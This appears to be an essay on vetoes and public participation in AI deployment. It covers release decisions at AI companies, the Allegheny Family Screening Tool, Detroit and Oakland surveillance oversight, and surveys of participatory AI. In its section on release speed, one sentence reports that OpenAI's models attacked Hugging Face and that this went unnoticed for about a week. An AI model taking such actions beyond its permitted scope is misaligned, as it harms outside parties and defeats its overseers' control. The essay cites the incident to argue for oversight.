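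In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind in London voted to seek union recognition, largely because of concern about military uses of their work. Their demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. But if Google refused to recognise the union and British authorities required it to, the company would normally have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the right to refuse projects would still depend on Google's agreement.

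An individual right to refuse protects an employee's conscience but rarely stops a project. Suppose a military contract needs 30 engineers and 200 have the necessary skills. The company would run short only if at least 171 refused. Refusal is more effective in small specialist teams, where a few people may be hard to replace.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies called for protection from retaliation when they raise concerns, and for an end to agreements that stop them from criticising their employers. OpenAI had already released most former employees from such agreements after a public outcry. California has since passed a law protecting some AI developers' employees who report catastrophic risks. Such reports could help a veto holder outside the company learn what is wrong with a model, but the employee who makes one still can't stop the release.

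Anthropic's employees have gained a formal vote through their special class of stock, but only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, they could join the founders in overruling the trust. That would give them more power to weaken an outside check on the company than to stop a release.

### Why companies keep the decision

Public commitments to involve stakeholders don't seem to have changed much of the ordinary work of AI companies. In a 2025 study, Kallina, Bohné and Singh compared 56 guidance documents on responsible AI with what practitioners said they do, in ten interviews and a survey of 130 people. The documents recommend involving stakeholders to redistribute power, understand a system's social setting, anticipate risks and strengthen public oversight. Practitioners mostly involve them for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers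 or complying with rules.

The researchers conclude that current practice contributes little to responsible AI. Their sample covers AI practitioners in general, so it doesn't show how the largest developers behave. Commercial motives explain much of this, since a company has much more reason to listen to a city that pays for its model than to the city's benefit applicants. Developers also have some legitimate reasons not to share a veto.

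Speed is probably the most obvious problem with a veto over releases. If a company releases a new model every two months, a 90-day objection procedure would still be running when the next model was ready, so a full procedure for every release would be unworkable. But Kolter's committee has delayed several models without stopping other releases, and veto holders could agree on conditions in advance and examine only the models that failed them. The need for speed is also a reason to have a power to pause. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and waiting for affected people to agree did not cause the delay.

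Confidentiality is a better objection, because the results of a cybersecurity test could help an attacker. OpenAI has shown one way to deal with this. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards. The evaluators work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and must disclose conflicts of interest. A few representatives of affected groups could work under similar rules, with an expert's help. But they would have to keep secrets from the people they represent, who would then find it harder to judge their work.

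Companies can also point out that they, not the veto holders, are legally responsible for their releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company plans to meet its duties in California and the European Union, and OpenAI could face penalties in California for not following it. This responsibility is a good reason not to let outsiders order a release, but a weak reason not to let them block one, because safety laws limit what a company may release and don't require it to release anything. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption from the veto.

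OpenAI's committee has its approval right under a contract, and the company could presumably sign a similar contract with a body chosen by the people affected. The company's directors have duties to shareholders, who could lose a lot of money from a veto, but the directors already have to disregard shareholders' interests on safety and security.

If one developer's veto holders stop a model, a less careful rival may release a similar one, leaving the people they wanted to protect no safer. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. If every developer followed this rule, the least careful one could still lead the others to lower their standards.

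The obvious remedy is to give every developer the same obligation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders have called for a slowdown until safeguards improve, and Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean the company won't slow down alone. A law could require an independent veto at every company that sells in a country, but it wouldn't bind developers that stay out of that market. The argument from competition also applies only to harms that a rival would cause anyway. A developer whose model handles a minority language badly can't excuse that by pointing to a competitor's cyberweapon.

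The last difficulty is that these models have users all over the world. Random selection can miss minorities even within one city, and a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include none of the roughly one million Māori almost nine times out of ten. Letting any such sample block a model for everybody would be hard to justify, and letting each small group do so would be even harder to justify.

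The argument against a worldwide public veto over releases is strong, but it doesn't follow that executives should make every decision alone. Requiring separate consent for each use would return much of the power to the people affected in a particular place. Developers could also give some groups a veto over specific choices in the model itself. For example, they could let Māori organisations block training on recordings their communities had collected. The company could then release a model trained without those recordings, and users in other countries would lose very little.

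## When a veto on paper does not give influence

A formal right to block a system can be ineffective for at least seven reasons, most of which an outsider can spot. For example, a Māori organisation with a veto over its community's recordings could not use it if a developer kept its training data secret, because the organisation would not know that the developer had collected them.

| How the veto loses force | Visible sign | Remedy |
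|---|---|---|
| Officials fix the question before the holders arrive | The first meeting comes after the tender or contract | Require the holders' consent before the tender |
| Holders lack information, time or experts | Files arrive late, or holders approve long lists in one vote | Start no deadline until the file is complete, and pay for an expert the holders choose |
| Holders depend on the body they must oppose | That body appoints them, pays them or can abolish them | Outside appointment, separate money and secret ballots |
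| The system enters as a pilot, purchase or update | It handles real cases before any vote | Apply the veto to any use that affects people, whatever its name |
| Officials treat an objection to the whole system as a technical defect | They offer repairs and never say why they won't stop | Make them answer the objection in the holders' own words |
| Overrides become routine | Officials set aside most vetoes for the same few reasons | Publish each override and what the system did afterwards |
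| Nobody enforces the block | The system still runs after a refusal | Stop payment and access automatically |

### A question settled by a tender

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania started using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When someone phoned in a report, the tool combined more than 100 factors for each child into a score from 1 to 20. Its data included records of earlier child welfare cases, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.

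The score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. But harm wasn't the target variable in the versions the county has described in detail. The second version, from late 2018, predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home, which a judge decides, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

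In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (October 2026) use the tool as their example of "foreclosure at procurement". They studied 22 public documents about three US systems, including eight about Allegheny. They looked at who speaks in each document, how officials describe the public's input, and what community groups said that the official documents leave out.

The county began in 2014 by issuing a tender for a team to design and implement decision-support tools and predictive analytics. After that, people could discuss what kind of predictive tool the county should have, but it was too late to discuss whether to have one.

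Pandey and Saxena cite 2019 research in which affected families objected to the use of poverty as evidence of a risk to children, but found no official document in which the county considered or rejected that objection. Two of the tool's designers co-wrote the 2019 research, so the objection did reach them, but they published the research nearly three years after the tool's launch.

The ethical review before the launch dealt with a narrower question. It argued that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". That is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts the tool's accuracy, but not to someone who thinks the county shouldn't hold poverty against parents even if it predicts what will happen to their children.

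Pandey and Saxena blame the way agencies keep records. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it decides in advance what to write down, such as the number of meetings, the groups that attended and the feedback they gave. A suggestion about one variable fits into such a record, but a demand to abandon the project doesn't. They call this the "legibility trap" and argue that better workshops can't fix it because officials set the categories before the workshops begin.

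### The county's account

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a much more open process, with community engagement as a priority throughout. It says the county collected feedback from outside groups and funders at three early meetings, then invited over 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings. It also says that feedback from the meetings influenced the project, but gives no example.

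It does give examples of its own staff's influence. The designers had left the current allegation out of the score because call screeners could judge it themselves. The screeners wanted it included, and the county agreed because including it increased their confidence in the score. Supervisors could also disregard the tool, and under the first version they decided against investigating 39% of the cases it labelled "mandatory". Staff therefore had a good deal of influence without a formal veto over the design, while the families the tool scored apparently had neither.

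Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation for the county, supports parts of both accounts. It describes the meetings as a way to inform outsiders about the county's decision to use predictive modelling, which suggests the decision had already been made. But the audiences included "consumer groups", so people who use the county's services may have had some representation. Discussions also covered whether the tool could worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. The presenters replied that the tool would ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less room for call screeners' biases.

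So someone did raise a concern close to the one about poverty, and the county treated it as a question of consistency. This fits Pandey and Saxena's claim that officials turn objections into technical questions, but it fits less well with their stronger claim that the county's process filtered out challenges to the tool's premise before participation began. Official documents can't show everything people said at the meetings.

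Blocking the tool might have been a mistake. According to the county, Stanford University's evaluation found that the tool identified more children who needed help, without a significant rise in investigations. The tool also reduced the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case. It did not reduce repeat reports about children whom the county had decided not to investigate.

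But the evaluators counted a child as needing help if the county later opened a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A parent who thinks the county opens too many cases against poor families wouldn't accept that as a measure of success. The staff's freedom to disagree with the tool also mattered. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study that found the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that workers reduced it to 9%. In 2019 the county was considering a stronger approach to make staff follow very high and very low scores more often.

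The county never offered a veto to anyone outside it. If people had received one at the open meetings, they could have refused the tool only by asking the county to throw away a design it was paying $500,000 for.

Even an early veto won't help if officials misread the objection. Amsterdam's developers treated a request to stop Smart Check as a list of improvements. One remedy is to ask veto holders separately whether the system should exist and what should change if it does. Officials would have to answer each objection separately, and someone independent would judge whether they had. Officials might still give a bad answer, but they would have to acknowledge any request to stop.

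### Too little time, help or independence

A family court judge told Hornby Zeller Associates that she supported the Allegheny tool. She lacked the knowledge to examine its algorithm but had confidence in the people who presented it. Her confidence may have been sensible, but a veto holder in her position would really be deciding whether to trust the presenters.

Oakland's privacy commission had more formal authority but still struggled to get information. Pandey and Saxena describe its nine members as volunteers with no full-time staff to collect evidence from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of breaking the city's surveillance ordinance by not giving the commission documents it had requested.

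Even veto holders who receive every document may not have time to read them. Suppose each member of the applicants' council has 60 hours a year for its work, and the city sends the council 40 proposals a year. If each proposal takes three hours to read, reading them all would take 120 hours. Members will probably skim the proposals or rely on the welfare department's summaries, and they will approve some systems they don't understand.

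The city could agree that no proposal goes ahead until the council has read the file and approved it. This would encourage officials to write shorter files and send fewer of them, but a harmless translation tool might wait a year. That is another reason to have a quick route for low-stakes tools. If the council approves 30 of the 40 proposals after half an hour each, it has 45 hours left for the other ten.

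Financial dependence is harder to see, because people rarely say they are afraid of losing money. After the launch in Allegheny, Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed a dozen people, half of them from the county's child welfare office. The others included service providers and someone from a foundation that the county had asked to fund the project. Their praise may well have been sincere, but an organisation that hopes for a county contract has a reason to keep its doubts to itself.

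A secret ballot would protect veto holders from retaliation by the department, but it would also prevent a migrants' organisation from checking how its own nominee voted. A reasonable compromise is to keep individual votes secret but publish the vote count and each side's reasons.

### Going around the veto holders

Pandey and Saxena report that in 2017 Detroit's police signed a contract to buy facial recognition without public input or the city council's approval. The police already had the system when the council voted in September 2020 on whether to extend it, and the council approved the extension.

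In 2021 Detroit passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, with an exception for emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). Tawana Petty, a campaigner who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising, objected that the police would decide what counted as an emergency, the council would approve these cases in closed session, and repeated extensions could defeat the policy.

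Some emergency exception is reasonable, since police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait for a public hearing. But a 30-day exception that police can renew 12 times can last more than a year. It would be safer to end any emergency use after a week unless the veto holders agree to extend it, and to make the police publish their reasons.

A veto that covers only large purchases has a similar weakness. If the city needs consent for contracts above $100,000, it can buy the same system in four parts for $90,000 each. It can also accept a free trial, which may affect thousands of people. The rule should therefore depend on how a system affects people rather than on its price.

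An override is a more open way around a veto. A high override rate could mean that good objections are being dismissed or that the veto holders are often wrong. Suppose the elected council overrides nine vetoes out of ten. If eight of those nine systems later meet every agreed threshold, most of the overrides were probably sound. If six of the nine miss a threshold, the council is either ignoring good objections or failing to understand them.

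Even when nobody overrides a refusal, someone still has to carry it out. The Oakland lawsuit shows that a binding law may not be enough, because campaigners had to go to court over the city's compliance. Few groups of benefit applicants could afford a lawsuit. The contract should require the supplier to cut off access within a day of a refusal, and should end payment at the same time. An independent auditor could check the logs to confirm that nobody is still using the system.

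Pandey and Saxena think Oakland partly escaped the legibility trap because of four conditions. The law provided for a binding refusal before any consultation took place, the oversight body was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and it had to report every year. These conditions are sensible, but the commission only advises the elected council, which makes the binding decision. Three cases are also too few to show which of the four conditions matters most.

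### What surveys of participation found

Few organisations have granted a formal veto, so nobody knows how often such vetoes fail. Two surveys give some idea of how much say outsiders get in AI projects. The older, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), covers 80 research papers that report using participatory methods.

All 80 projects involved people in the user interface, such as how the system explains its output, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values through methods such as interviews and role-playing, 57 did so only once.

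None of the projects let participants rule out AI. But published projects may understate how often participants have this power, because a team whose participants rejected AI would probably not have published a paper on how it designed an AI system.

Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, who often wanted to give people more power. But they had too little time or money, and their organisations would usually discuss how to use AI, not whether to use it. One felt "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course.

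A newer collection looks much more encouraging. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 projects, of which 85 involved people in problem formulation and 33 in deployment.

| | Delgado and colleagues | Mushkani |
|---|---|---|
| What the collection contains | 80 research papers | 131 projects |
| How a project gets in | Its authors report using participatory methods | Public documents show a way for outsiders to influence decisions |
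| People help shape the purpose or problem | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
| People have input on the model | 8 (10%), including its features, objective or thresholds | 9 (7%) in model development, 16 (12%) in training |

The admission rule probably explains much of the difference in the third row. Mushkani leaves out projects that only tested a product on users or made vague promises about participation. Suppose 1,000 projects consult outsiders and 100 of them let people help define the problem. If a collection includes 85 of those 100, plus 46 others in which people influenced something else, it will contain 131 projects. About 65% of the projects in the collection will involve people in problem formulation, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

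Mushkani warns against using the atlas as a census or an estimate of how common participation is. The searches were mainly in English and German, and projects with good websites were easier to find. The evidence is also uneven, and 25 records received the lowest of three grades. Taking part in problem formulation also doesn't mean people could have said no.

Only three projects count as co-governance, where one would expect outsiders to share control. But another 39 are community-led, and a community that really runs a project needs a veto over it less. The low co-governance count therefore doesn't mean that people lacked power in the other 128 projects.

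The two surveys agree much more closely about the model itself, which outsiders rarely help to build. Five case studies in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) mostly fit this pattern. In one, quality inspectors for the LEGO Group helped to design a system that shows them where to measure parts. They rejected augmented-reality glasses, so the team built a display into the table, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods.

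This wasn't necessarily a loss for the workers. They had helped to identify the problem, that nearly symmetrical parts caused many of the errors, and they may not have cared which kind of neural network recognised the parts. They could also reject the glasses without a formal veto, as the cancer doctors did with the Watson adviser. Patients had much more at stake in the target variable of the US hospital algorithm than the workers had in the type of network, because the target variable determined who got extra care.

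People can also contribute to a model without having much power. Someone proving they are human by picking out photographs may be helping to train an image classifier, usually without pay. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation as work", and distinguish it from consultation and from long-term partnerships that aim at justice. Like Birhane and colleagues, they warn against participation-washing. For example, workshops that cities require before approving a building project can end up being held just for show.

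A veto that exists only on paper can make participation-washing worse. A city that only consults people can claim just that it asked for their views, but if they had a veto and didn't use it, the city can claim that they agreed, even if they never saw the file.

### Why counting vetoes misleads

A veto can work without anyone using it. Suppose the city checks 700 benefit applications a year, the finance department wants 1,000, and the applicants want 500. If the applicants hold a veto, the department knows that they would refuse an increase, so it doesn't propose one. The record shows no vetoes, but the applicants have avoided 300 extra checks a year.

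A right can also go unused because people don't know when to use it or have given up. Employers in Sweden must negotiate important changes, but few of the Unionen branches there had discussed the AI that employers had introduced. A lack of formal disputes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that everyone is satisfied.

Two hypothetical councils have each considered 20 proposals in three years and vetoed none. The first council's city changed 14 proposals after the council objected, while the second council's city changed none. The first council seems to have more influence, although anyone who read only their rules would put both on the same rung of Arnstein's ladder.

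The second council may still have influence, because its city may have removed anything objectionable before submitting the proposals. The number of objections would help to show whether this happened. If the council objected to 12 proposals, got no changes and still never used its veto, the veto probably gives it no influence. If it never objected, somebody should ask its members why, without officials in the room. The city's early drafts would also show whether officials had softened their plans in advance.

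Of the first council's 14 changes, perhaps five only altered the wording of leaflets and three would have happened anyway. That leaves six proposals in which the council's objections changed the target variable, the data, a threshold or the consequences for people. The changes also differ in size, and sparing 440 honest applicants an investigation is more important than rewriting any number of leaflets.

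The second version of the Allegheny tool no longer used data on public benefits. Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that it excluded the data because its current data feeds no longer matched the historical records behind the first version. The change could easily be mistaken for a response to the objection about poverty.

Even six important changes might not be due to the veto. If a similar city that only consults people makes six such changes to 20 proposals, the veto may have added nothing. It would be better to compare the same city before and after it introduced the veto, though a new mayor or a scandal could also change how officials behave. Twenty proposals are too few to detect a small difference, but a gap as large as 14 to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

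### A short test for outsiders

A journalist or a resident could choose the most disputed recent proposal and ask six questions:

1. Did the veto holders see it before the tender, contract or pilot?
2. Did they have the full file, enough time to read it and an expert they had chosen?
3. Could the body behind the proposal cut their pay, remove them or abolish their council?
4. What was their strongest objection, in their own words, and did the official reply answer it?
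5. What changed in the target variable, data, thresholds or consequences, and would it have changed anyway?
6. If they had refused, who could have overridden them, and who would have switched the system off?

A veto fails the test if the answer to the first or last question is bad, because it is of little use if it comes too late or nobody enforces it. The other answers are matters of degree. The outsider should put those questions to the holders as well as to officials, and the dates, the file, the letters and the contract should settle most disagreements. If the city refuses to release these documents, the outsider should find out whether the veto holders ever received them.
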